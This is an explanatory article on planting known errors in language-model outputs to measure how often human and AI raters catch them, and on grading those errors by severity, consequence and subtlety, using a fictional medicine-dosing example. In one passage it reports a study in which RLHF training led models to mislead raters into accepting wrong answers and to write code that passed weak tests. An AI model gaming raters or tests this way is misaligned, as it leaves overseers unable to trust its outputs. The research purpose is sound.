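# Grading the severity and consequence of errors planted in model outputs

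## Why researchers plant errors and grade them

Researchers plant errors to measure how well a reader checks a piece of work. They put a known mistake, called a planted error, into a text, program or answer, give it to someone to judge, and record whether that person reports the mistake. Software engineers used the method on programs in the 1970s, and AI researchers now use it on the outputs of language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The rater is the person or model that judges the output, and the catch rate is the share of planted errors that raters report. Some researchers also grade each planted error by how much it matters, so they can report how serious the missed errors were as well as how many.

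### Ratings as training material

Interest in what raters miss comes largely from the way companies train these models. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text on a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored as highly as possible.

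The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

Human ratings are still in use. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer) and preferences between pairs of answers as the two dominant forms of feedback for training models in fields where nobody can verify an answer automatically. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid crowd workers do to improve its models.

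The reward model gives every answer a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which answer a rater will choose. Suppose raters compare a sound answer with one that contains a mistake, and nobody notices the mistake. Their choices split about evenly, the two numbers end up close together, and training puts no pressure on the model to avoid the mistake. If the flawed answer reads better, raters choose it more often and training pushes the model towards it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that a weak preference between two outputs need not mean they are equally good, since the comparison may have failed to bring out the difference between them.

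*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an ordinary training run can make a model better at getting people to accept wrong outputs. Models were trained to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs, and people had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, the raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the set-up, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. On the question-answering task, with a reward model built from judgments of such answers, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The programming reward was especially easy to earn, since a program only had to pass the two simplest tests for its problem. After training, the model wrote more programs that were partly wrong but still passed every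 test the raters tried.

These models were small by current standards and the raters had limited time, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to a commercial system, but the direction of the effect is harder to dismiss. OpenAI described the same difficulty in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become more subtle and harder for the people comparing its answers to spot.

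### Counting what raters miss

Researchers can't measure what share of errors a rater misses unless they know how many errors there were. They usually don't know this for mistakes a model makes by itself, because they can collect the errors that raters reported but not the ones that everyone overlooked.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with testing on errors that people have already found. The OpenAI team was building CriticGPT, a model that comments on faults in ChatGPT's code. One of the team's two test sets held natural bugs, which an earlier rater had pointed out in the normal course of work. The team noted that such bugs were "already caught by a person once", and so tended to be easier for people to spot. A catch rate on that set would leave out any bugs the first rater had missed, and raters missed many. The critic models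 found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless.

An answer key partly solves the problem. Wen and colleagues used questions with known answers and programs with thorough test suites, so they could count the wrong answers that raters accepted. But such a key shows only that the final answer is wrong, not which sentence or line went wrong, and legal summaries and medical advice often have no key.

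Planting errors gives researchers a known total to measure reviews against. For their other test set, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert new, subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and to explain each bug in writing as if they had just found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an early critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this rule. Other contractors then reviewed the code without seeing the explanations, taking a median of about fifty minutes each, and the researchers could check every review against the written record of what was wrong. The record also helps people who compare free-form criticisms. They often struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint is valid or whether a review left out something important, and a known bug gives them something definite to look for.

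The arithmetic is simple:

catch rate = planted errors that the rater reported ÷ planted errors that the rater was shown.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing tools. The best tool reported 71 of the errors. Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding whether a comment refers to the planted error, and Litvak used a language model for this, with some spot checks. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and matched comments to errors using the majority verdict of three models, each from a different company. All three models gave the same verdict in 93.5% of cases.

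A catch rate on its own is easy to inflate, because a rater who objects to every sentence will catch every planted error without being useful. In Litvak's results, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. With reasoning turned off, it made 704 comments and caught 66. The several hundred other comments at each setting presumably include some that identify real faults in the original papers and some that are mistaken, but Litvak acknowledges not measuring which.

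So a planted-error study also needs copies with no error in them. A report of an error where there is none is a false alarm, and the rate has the same form as before:

false-alarm rate = error-free items that the rater called wrong ÷ error-free items that the rater was shown.

Error-free items are harder to obtain than they sound. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each reviewing system four versions of every paper, one untouched and three with four planted errors each. The untouched papers had faults of their own, so the team had to sort complaints about them into confirmed problems, false alarms and unclear cases. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, avoided most of this work by using a program to generate worksheets for medical physics calculations, such as radiation doses. Half were correct and half had one planted error, and language models had to identify which were which. Nusrat also found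 that a checker could catch 37% of the errors, with false alarms on 5% of the correct items, without doing any calculation. A 37% catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model checked the calculations.

Planted errors can also test human raters. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve people with teaching experience review an AI system's scores for teaching videos, after replacing some of the scores with ones at least two points off. The experts knew the system could be wrong, but they weren't told that any scores had been altered, because raters who expect planted errors read differently. The team compared the experts' agreement with 26 planted scores and 80 sound ones. In random pairs of one planted and one sound score, the planted score had less agreement about 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

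Users can't judge how far to trust an alarm from the two rates alone, because that also depends on how common errors are outside the study. Suppose a rater catches 90% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct answers. Among 1,000 answers of which ten are flawed, the rater would flag nine flawed answers and 99 sound ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be real. In a test set where half the items are flawed, nine alarms in ten would be real. Nusrat made the same calculation for the weaker models in the benchmark when they were given only a colleague's final result, and found that if 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of their alarms would point to a real error.

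### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Software engineers were the first to find that planted errors can be a poor guide to natural ones. Harlan Mills developed the technique in 1972 to estimate how many bugs a program still contained. Suppose a tester finds eight of ten planted bugs and twenty natural ones. If the tester is equally good at finding both kinds, those twenty are 80% of the natural bugs, so there were 25 in all and five remain. The estimate depends on that assumption. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), the method has given successful estimates for bugs that are easy to find but has failed for difficult ones, and the people who plant errors may not think of some kinds that occur naturally.

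Evidence from AI systems is mixed on whether planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) concerns a system that answers questions by querying a database and holds back answers that look doubtful. Checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70 to 90% of the answers with planted errors, while the system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that its model had produced unaided. The first figure somewhat overstates how well the system catches planted errors, because it had already held back a third or more of those answers before anyone altered them. In the CriticGPT study, the planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, and more severe on average. This is less surprising given that McAleese and colleagues had asked for subtle bugs and tested them against a critic, while their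 natural bugs were ones that somebody had already noticed.

A catch rate depends on both the rater and the particular set of errors. Litvak worries that the errors AI reviewers are bad at catching could be the common and important ones. The study drew its errors evenly from a list of types without knowing how often each occurs in real papers. Grading errors by severity can't make planted errors resemble natural ones, but it lets a researcher report results separately for trivial and serious errors. Such grading is fairly rare, at least in research on AI reviewing. Zubeldia and colleagues compared eleven earlier AI reviewing systems and benchmarks and found none that had looked at severity.

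### Four flawed answers about one dose

Halvorin is an invented children's medicine. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, at most four times a day, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 mL. A parent asks an assistant how much to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The child needs 15 × 20 = 300 mg. The syrup contains 120 ÷ 5 = 24 mg per mL, so the dose is 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5 mL. A correct answer would be: "Give 300 mg of Halvorin. The syrup contains 24 mg per mL, so that is 12.5 mL. Do not give it more than four times a day."

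A researcher makes four copies of this answer and plants one error in each.

| Planted error | Correct answer | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name | Halvorin | Halvroin |
| Wrong strength | 24 mg per mL, so 12.5 mL | 25 mg per mL, so 12.5 mL |
| Wrong dose | 300 mg, so 12.5 mL | 360 mg, so 15 mL |
| Missing limit | not more than four times a day | (sentence deleted) |

No other medicine has a name like Halvroin, so the parent will still pick up the right bottle. The numbers in the copy with the wrong strength are inconsistent, since 12.5 mL at 25 mg per mL would be 312.5 mg, but a parent who measures out 12.5 mL still gives the right amount. In the copy with the wrong dose, 15 mL follows correctly from 360 mg, but the 360 mg comes from a mistake in multiplying the child's weight, so the child gets 20% too much each time. The copy without the limit contains no false statement,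 but a parent with a feverish child might give a fifth or sixth dose.

Suppose two raters read all four copies. One reports only the misspelling and the wrong strength, and the other reports only the wrong dose and the missing limit. Both have a catch rate of 50%, but that rate doesn't show whether the errors they missed were equally serious.

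## Severity, consequence and subtlety

To tell which of the two Halvorin raters did worse, a researcher needs to know the consequence, severity and subtlety of each error they missed. The wrong dose changes how much medicine the child gets (consequence), a pharmacist would call it a bad mistake (severity), and a parent who doesn't redo the multiplication won't see it (subtlety). Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same.

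### Three definitions

An error's consequence is the change it makes to the outcome of the task. To find it, a researcher first decides what the outcome is, then compares the outcome with and without the error. If the outcome of the Halvorin answer is the volume the parent measures out and how often, the wrong dose has a consequence, because the parent measures out 15 mL instead of 12.5 mL, but the wrong strength has none.

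Severity is a grader's rating, on a scale, of how bad an error is, so it depends on the grader and the scale as well as on the error. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and language models rated the same 64 items. People rated colour errors about 20 points less severe than the baseline type of error, while GPT-4o rated the two about equally severe.

Subtlety is how hard an error is to notice, regardless of its consequences. The natural measure is the share of raters who miss it, which depends on who the raters are and what they can see.

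In a study of AI agents in a simulated hospital record system, severity, consequence and subtlety do not always vary together. The agents looked up laboratory results and ordered medicines. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct records of their work, planted one error in each of 416 copies, and had six language models judge whether the agent had acted safely. Fixed rules, which no clinician reviewed, put each error on one of four levels of potential harm. Failing to order magnesium is the same omission whatever the patient's blood test showed, but the rules put it on the top level when the result was below 1.0 mg/dL. They also put a dose ten times too high on the top level and a dose ten times too low one level down.

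Ghafouri recorded separately whether each error changed the agent's final answer. None of the 18 dose errors did, although each put a wrong dose into an order. A tenfold overdose of potassium therefore has no consequence if the outcome is the final answer, but could cause a death if the outcome is the order. A study that reports how many of its errors "changed the answer" has to state what it counts as the answer.

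Changing how much of the record the judges saw affected only the subtlety of these errors. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged records with answer-preserving errors no more often than the correct originals, because the two looked identical. When they also saw the agent's actions and the system's replies, the gap between the two flag rates rose to 81 percentage points.

Larger numerical errors are not always more visible. *Tools Fail* (2024), a study of whether models notice wrong results from a calculator, compared the numerical difference between the right and wrong results with the number of characters that differed, and found only a loose correlation (0.49, where 1 is perfect). For example, changing 123 to −123 makes the result wrong by 246 but adds only one character, while changing it to 119 makes the result wrong by 4 but alters two characters.

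### Errors that matter and errors that show

If severity is set aside for a moment, the other two properties give four combinations.

| | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Matters** | Code: the program stops with an error message every time it runs. Answer: "give 125 mL" of Halvorin, half a cup of syrup, where the dose is 12.5 mL. | Code: a function meant to open only files in the folder /safedir checks that the path starts with those letters, so it also opens files in /safedir-old. Answer: the limit of four doses a day is missing. |
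| **Does not matter** | Code: a misspelled word in a comment, which the computer ignores. Answer: "Halvroin". | Code: a wrong line in a part of the program that never runs. Answer: the strength of the syrup is 25 mg per mL instead of 24, but the volume is right. |

The folder check is a real example written by ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues show CriticGPT pointing out the flaw in it. In the same review, CriticGPT warned that opening the file only for reading could create vulnerabilities, and the team acknowledges that the model sometimes overstates how severe a problem is. A bad grader can therefore give a harmless line a high severity rating even though the program hasn't changed.

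Errors often belong in the right-hand column because the evidence against them is elsewhere. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted false statements in research papers. One kind of edit added "(p = 0.08)" to a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline". Anyone who knows that the usual threshold is 0.05 can see the contradiction within the sentence. Another kind changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods", which reads smoothly, and a reader can tell it is false only by checking the results.

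There is evidence that many unnoticed errors in code are harmful. In mutation testing, programmers make small deliberate changes to a program and check whether its tests fail. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) used language models to write the changes and examined 65 that had passed even an extended set of tests. Only nine were harmless, because the program still gave the right results for every input it was meant to handle. Another 49 were serious bugs that appeared only for unusual inputs.

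Graders are also poor at predicting subtlety. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o plant one error in each of 2,092 answers and had a second GPT-4o call score its subtlety from 1 to 5, with 5 for errors that take expertise to detect. Those scores correlated at only −0.115 with how well seven AI judges did on the items. The team had regenerated most low-scoring errors, which narrowed the range of scores and would weaken any correlation, so the true relation is probably somewhat stronger. Still, counting the raters who miss an error is a better way to measure how hard it is to notice.

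### Scales that mix the properties

Some scales with "severity" in their name measure something closer to how noticeable an error is. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), annotators marked errors in machine-written text and graded each one's severity, because errors vary in "how jarring they are to a reader". The lowest level was for errors with almost no impact on the quality of the text, and the highest was for errors that almost completely ruin it. A Halvorin answer with the wrong dose is readable, so it would presumably get the lowest grade on this scale. Zubeldia and colleagues also use "severity" for three levels named subtle, clear and blatant.

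Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, do the opposite and grade some defects as more severe because they are harder to notice. They collected real software changes that introduced a defect which a later change repaired. A language model judged what each defect affected, how many users would run into it, and whether those users would see an error message or silently get a wrong result. A fixed rule turned these judgements into a grade. A defect that gives wrong results only in a rarely used feature is major if it is silent and minor if users see an error message.

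Patel and colleagues grade a defect by how visibly the program fails when it runs, with silent defects graded higher. That makes sense for a software team deciding what to fix first, since silent defects do damage for longer. It would be a bad scale for testing whether raters catch serious errors more often, because some errors would have received a high grade for being silent. Silent defects aren't always harder for raters to catch, though, since a reviewer who reads the code might find them just as easily.

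### How OpenAI collected its hard bugs

The CriticGPT study shows how selecting errors for subtlety can also produce a set with an unusual severity. Its critics were GPT-4-family models from 2024, so its catch rates are a poor guide to current systems, but McAleese and colleagues described in unusual detail how they obtained their errors.

Contractors inserted each bug into a ChatGPT answer that was mostly Python code, and they were supposed to check that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. The team found that this check made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to spot. Over several months, the team replaced the critic twice, so contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

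The same contractor then compared four reviews of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own descriptions of the bugs. The contractor rated each review on a seven-point scale for whether it pointed out the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to rate their own reviews more generously than independent raters did. To check whether the edits left an obvious trace, the team also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models struggled to do so.

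Graders rated severity directly and gave the inserted bugs higher ratings on average than the natural ones. Human-written reviews more often counted as comprehensive when the bugs were natural, which is evidence that the inserted bugs were also harder to catch.

The two findings are not fully independent, because a review counted as comprehensive if it missed no clear and severe problem. A reviewer could pass that test despite overlooking a trivial bug but not a security hole. The inserted bugs may therefore have seemed harder to catch partly because they were more severe. Comparing the share of reviewers who named the bug in each set would have been cleaner.

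Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a review named the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues put this down to the first question being more objective. When two contractors compared the overall quality of the same two reviews, they often disagreed if the code was a low-rated answer straight from ChatGPT's training data, and agreed considerably more if it had an inserted bug with a written description. High agreement about the reviews doesn't mean the contractors would have given the bug itself the same severity.

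Agreement also affected training. Critics trained only on reviews of unaltered code did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs, and the team suspects that the noisier comparisons produced a worse reward model. But training mostly on inserted bugs made CriticGPT relatively better at finding those than natural ones, and in practice it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare in the inserted set.

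McAleese and colleagues suggest that models could insert the bugs in future, which might make them more like the mistakes that models really make. A later experiment with student programs gives some reason for doubt, because bugs that looked realistic individually were not realistic as a set. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 84% of the model-written programs for the work of real students and found the mistakes in them more plausible than authentic ones. But over two thirds of the model-written bugs were faulty conditions or faulty boundaries, while the real students' errors were far more varied.

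### What selection does to severity

The rule that a critic must miss a bug at least once in three attempts sets a standard only for subtlety, but it can change how severe the surviving bugs are. If the critic finds a bug with independent probability p on each attempt, the bug survives with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic finds half the time survives 87.5% of the time, and one that it finds 90% of the time survives about 27% of the time.

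Suppose contractors write 50 minor bugs that the critic finds 90% of the time and 50 serious ones that it finds half the time. About 14 minor bugs and 44 serious ones survive, so the serious share rises from 50% to 76% even though nobody selected for severity. If the two detection rates were swapped, the rule would push the set just as far towards minor bugs.

Li and colleagues provide a real example, though it involves types of error instead of severity grades. They planted 2,092 errors, split equally among invented facts, reversed logic, overstated claims and omitted conditions. When they kept only the 245 items that at least one of their seven judges had got wrong, invented facts made up 62% and reversed logic 6.5%. If graders considered invented facts worse than reversed logic, the average severity would have risen too. Li and colleagues recognized that this selection was circular and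 built a second hard set without using the judges' mistakes. Each type made up between 22% and 28% of that set.

Selection can also favor obvious errors. For a test of AI judges, *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) discarded 34 cases because human reviewers could not find the error. This guards against cases with no real error, but it also removes real errors that are hard to see, which a test of judges needs most.

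It isn't clear how much of the severity gap in the CriticGPT study came from its rule. Contractors who were paid to insert bugs may have thought trivial ones weren't worth inserting, and the natural bugs were only those a rater had already noticed. McAleese and colleagues report that the rule made the bugs subtler, but they don't report severity with and without it.

### Why the two effects can't be separated afterwards

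Suppose raters catch 80% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones, regardless of severity. If 80% of the serious errors a researcher plants are subtle but only 20% of the minor ones are, the raters will catch 48% of the serious errors (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80%) and 72% of the minor ones, and will seem to neglect serious errors. With the proportions swapped, the two catch rates swap too, and the raters will seem especially good at catching serious errors. The two totals alone can't show that severity had no effect. The researcher needs enough errors in all four combinations of severity and subtlety to compare serious with minor errors that are equally hard to see.

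In Ghafouri's study, judges who saw the full record did 16 percentage points better on errors at the highest level of harm than on the rest, on the same measure of flag rates. But only 12 of the 416 errors were at that level, and nine of those were wrong doses, which the judges were good at finding anyway, so Ghafouri treats the comparison as exploratory. A fairer comparison might be between tenfold overdoses and tenfold underdoses, since the edits look similar but the rules grade them differently.

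Severity can also affect a catch rate after the rater has noticed the error. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges gave for calling a record safe. In nine, the judge acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record and passed it anyway. In the study of database queries, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, an AI judge objected to 58 planted errors of one kind, but the overall score still let 11 of those answers through. A catch rate counts all of these as misses, along with errors the rater never noticed.

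## Cosmetic, local and answer-changing errors

A researcher can often find out what an error changes, without asking anyone how bad it looks, by correcting it, leaving the rest of the work alone, and checking whether the outcome of the task is different. This repair test sorts planted errors into three grades. An answer-changing error is one whose correction changes the outcome. A local error is a false statement or step that doesn't affect the outcome. A cosmetic error is a flaw of form that affects neither the outcome nor any claim.

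### Running the test on the Halvorin answers

Whoever plants an error already has the original output to use as the repaired copy. If the outcome is how much syrup the parent measures out and how often, the test takes four steps.

1. Restore the original wording of the altered passage.
2. Rework anything in the answer that depends on that passage.
3. Compare the outcome before and after. If it differs, the error is answer-changing.
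4. If the outcome is the same, check whether the repair changed any claim. If it did, the error is local. If not, it is cosmetic.

| Planted error | Repair | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halvroin" | "Halvorin" | 12.5 mL before and after; no claim changes | Cosmetic |
| 25 mg per mL, so 12.5 mL | 24 mg per mL, so 12.5 mL | 12.5 mL before and after; the stated strength changes | Local |
| 360 mg, so 15 mL | 300 mg, so 12.5 mL | 15 mL becomes 12.5 mL | Answer-changing |
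| No daily limit | Limit restored | A possible fifth dose becomes four at most | Answer-changing, for parents who would have given the fifth dose |

Step 2 is easy to forget. If the researcher only changes 360 to 300, the answer reads "300 mg, so 15 mL". The parent still measures out 15 mL, and the researcher wrongly grades a 20% overdose as local.

The wrong strength shows the opposite risk, reworking too much of the text. At the false strength of 25 mg per mL, the volume would be 300 ÷ 25 = 12 mL. This copy gives 12.5 mL, so the volume doesn't depend on the false strength and the error is local. If the researcher had carried the error through to 12 mL, the same mistake would be answer-changing, which is why a grade applies to a finished text and not to a type of mistake.

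*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses this to test whether an AI judge reads the reasoning in mathematical solutions or only looks at the result. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the correct final answer. Another replaces only the final answer with a wrong one and leaves the sound reasoning intact. A third replaces the correct value with the same wrong number wherever it appears, so that the reasoning supports the wrong answer. Each edit determines whether the final answer is right, so nobody has to grade the answers. If the judge accepts more solutions with the third edit than with the second, it is rewarding consistency between the reasoning and the answer.

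### What counts as the outcome

The repair test needs an outcome to compare, which depends on the kind of work. For a school maths problem, it is usually the final answer. For a program, it is what the program does when it runs, which in practice often means whether it passes tests. For a scientific paper, it could be whether the evidence still supports the main claim. For advice or a business report, it is what the reader decides to do.

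Auditors have long judged errors by whether they could affect a reader's decisions. Under international auditing standards, a misstatement in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on those accounts. The standards also cover omissions and require auditors to consider misstatements both individually and together. Many auditors start from a percentage, such as 5% of profit. In 1999 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned them not to rely on a percentage alone, partly because a small misstatement can turn a loss into a profit.

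Materiality is more lenient than the strict repair test. If a Halvorin answer gives 12.6 mL instead of 12.5 mL, the volume has changed, but few parents could measure the difference and no doctor would worry about it. To avoid grading this error as answer-changing, a researcher has to set a tolerance, preferably before seeing which errors the raters caught.

Software testers have a much stricter standard for a change that makes no difference. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers using the rule "if a is greater than b, return a; otherwise return b". In mutation testing, a programmer could change "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". The new rule differs only when the two numbers are equal, and then it returns the same number. Testers call such a change an equivalent mutant because it alters no behaviour on any input. No test can catch equivalent mutants, so testers try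 to exclude them when calculating the share of changes their tests caught. No general procedure can decide whether any two programs behave identically, so somebody usually has to read the code to identify equivalent mutants.

An immaterial misstatement is still false, so it is a local error, and a rater who overlooks it has missed something. An equivalent mutant isn't an error, so studies that plant errors automatically need to remove such edits. Otherwise, they will count raters as missing errors that don't exist, and the catch rate will come out too low.

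### Right answers with wrong steps

A solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. Under the repair test, that step is local as long as the outcome is the final answer and no other error compensates for it. Such steps are common in difficult mathematics.

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions to mathematics problems from twelve openly available models and had people with doctoral-level training mark the earliest wrong step in each. They then looked only at solutions with correct final answers.

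| Source of problems | Level | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. The annotators counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the rise with difficulty is large and appeared for every model. All of these solutions would have passed a check against an answer key.

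Counting such steps automatically is risky. *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering calculations, had an AI judge look for wrong steps inside correct answers. A domain expert read 15 of the flagged steps and confirmed only seven as errors. The judge and an automatic arithmetic check together found only 36% of the flawed steps in these answers.

Zheng and colleagues asked for the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution calculates x = 2 where x should be 3, the following lines may be valid algebra on the wrong number. The repair test handles this because correcting x and reworking the rest removes the later false lines, so they are effects of one error and don't need separate grades.

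Whether a faulty step is harmless depends on what the solution is for. A proof is judged on its reasoning, so any wrong step invalidates it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses open-ended problems from advanced mathematics, accepts a solution only if every step is correct. Human annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. Under this rule every error is answer-changing, even one that would be local in a problem with a numerical answer.

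### Rare inputs and pairs of errors

The repair test is easy to apply when a task has one input and the work has one error. It gets harder with more inputs or more errors.

A bug may affect only a few of a program's many possible inputs. The folder check that CriticGPT criticized works correctly until somebody asks for a file in a folder such as /safedir-old. If the researcher's tests don't include such a folder, the program passes before and after the repair, and the bug looks local. But it is answer-changing for an attacker, who can choose the folder. The researcher can report the share of inputs on which the original and repaired programs behave differently, instead of a yes or no. A bug that affects one run in 10,000 produces about 100 wrong results a day in a program that runs a million times daily. This share is a poor measure of how serious a security bug is, however, because attackers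 don't choose inputs at random.

Two errors can also cancel out. If a Halvorin answer gives the dose as 360 mg instead of 300 mg and the strength as 28.8 mg per mL instead of 24, both are 20% too high and the volume is still correct, at 360 ÷ 28.8 = 12.5 mL. Repairing only the dose gives 300 ÷ 28.8 = 10.4 mL, and repairing only the strength gives 360 ÷ 24 = 15 mL. Each error is therefore answer-changing by the definition, even though the parent gives the right amount. Repairing both leaves the volume unchanged, so the pair as a whole is local. An error graded answer-changing affects the outcome, but it doesn't always do harm.

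The reverse problem arises when either of two errors would be enough to make the answer wrong. Suppose children can take Halvorin only if they weigh at least 10 kg and don't take a certain other medicine. The assistant is asked whether a child may have it, and the right answer is yes. The flawed answer is no, and it gives two false reasons: that the child weighs 9 kg, and that the child takes the other medicine. Correcting either error alone leaves the answer at no, so the test grades both as local, although together they are the whole reason for the wrong answer. Lawyers know this as a weakness of the "but for" test of causation. If two fires reach a house together and either would have destroyed it, the "but for" test counts neither as a cause, because the house would have burned down without it.

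Repairing the errors in every combination solves both problems, but the work grows quickly, since two errors give four versions of the text and four errors give 16. Most researchers would do better to plant one error in each copy. Even then, an unnoticed natural error in the original can interact with the planted one, which is another reason to start from work that somebody has checked.

### Outcomes that depend on the reader

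Some tasks have no single right answer. Two good translations of a sentence can differ in almost every word, and two sound letters of advice can recommend different things. The repair test still works in principle if the outcome measured is what readers believe or do. A researcher could randomly assign readers to see either the flawed or the repaired version, then compare the share of each group that makes a given decision. Detecting a small difference would take hundreds of readers.

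Researchers more often ask a judge to predict an error's effect. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) studies translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It defines a minor error as a limited problem that "does not materially mislead the reader about the passage's main meaning". A major error materially changes the meaning, for instance by reversing a statement or assigning an action to the wrong person. Three language models graded each translation by majority vote. The definition is close to the auditors' idea of materiality, but the grades are predictions, and nobody checked whether readers were misled.

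The same slip can have different consequences in different parts of one paper. Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008), in *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, discuss a chi-square statistic of 1.07 that was misprinted as 1.70. A chi-square statistic summarizes how far data depart from what a hypothesis predicts. They consider the misprint undesirable but not very troubling, because such slips tend not to affect the rest of the analysis. They contrast it with the same slip in a relative risk, which compares how often a disease occurs in people with and without some exposure. A relative risk of 1.07 means 7% more cases, and 1.70 means 70% more. If 1,000 people would have fallen ill anyway, that is the difference between 70 extra cases and 700. A paper may report dozens of these estimates, and any of them might later be used in a policy analysis.

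Their article also shows how a cut-off can make an error consequential. Two earlier researchers had tested whether the last digits of p-values printed in the journal *Nature* were evenly spread. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true. The researchers got a p-value of 0.043 using the wrong statistical test, and another author's correction gave 0.086. Since scientists conventionally call a result significant below 0.05, that author concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

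By that standard the original mistake was answer-changing. Phillips and colleagues disagreed, because 0.043 and 0.086 both mean that chance alone would rarely produce digits so uneven, and a reader should draw much the same conclusion from either. They then collected 190 more p-values from *Nature*, and the p-value for the combined data was below 0.001. Judged by the strength of the evidence, the wrong test was close to a local error.

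### Planting an error and watching the answer

Researchers measure an error's consequence directly in experiments on chains of thought, the working that a language model writes out before its answer. They run the repair test in reverse, planting an error in sound working and checking whether the answer changes.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, is an early study that planted errors in a model's written working. To test whether the model used that working at all, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken one that a model had written, let the model continue from there, and asked for a final answer. If the answer stays the same however wrong the working is, the working probably didn't produce it. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the results varied widely, and larger models tended to depend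 less on what they had written.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a similar method on a larger scale. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step of each answer, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Across 21,238 trials, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The last figure may be somewhat high, because in one group of BIG-Bench Hard cases, human annotators thought the model had ignored the altered step in 40% of the trials that an automatic rule had counted as following it.

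The error types also differed between the three sets. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operators in the GSM8K problems, but changed the wording in the other two sets, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong option. They therefore tested the missing combinations too. Wording changes in GSM8K problems led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases, and number changes in the multi-step arithmetic tasks of BIG-Bench Hard did so in 64.5%. Of the variation that their statistical model explains, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% to task difficulty and 0.8% to error type.

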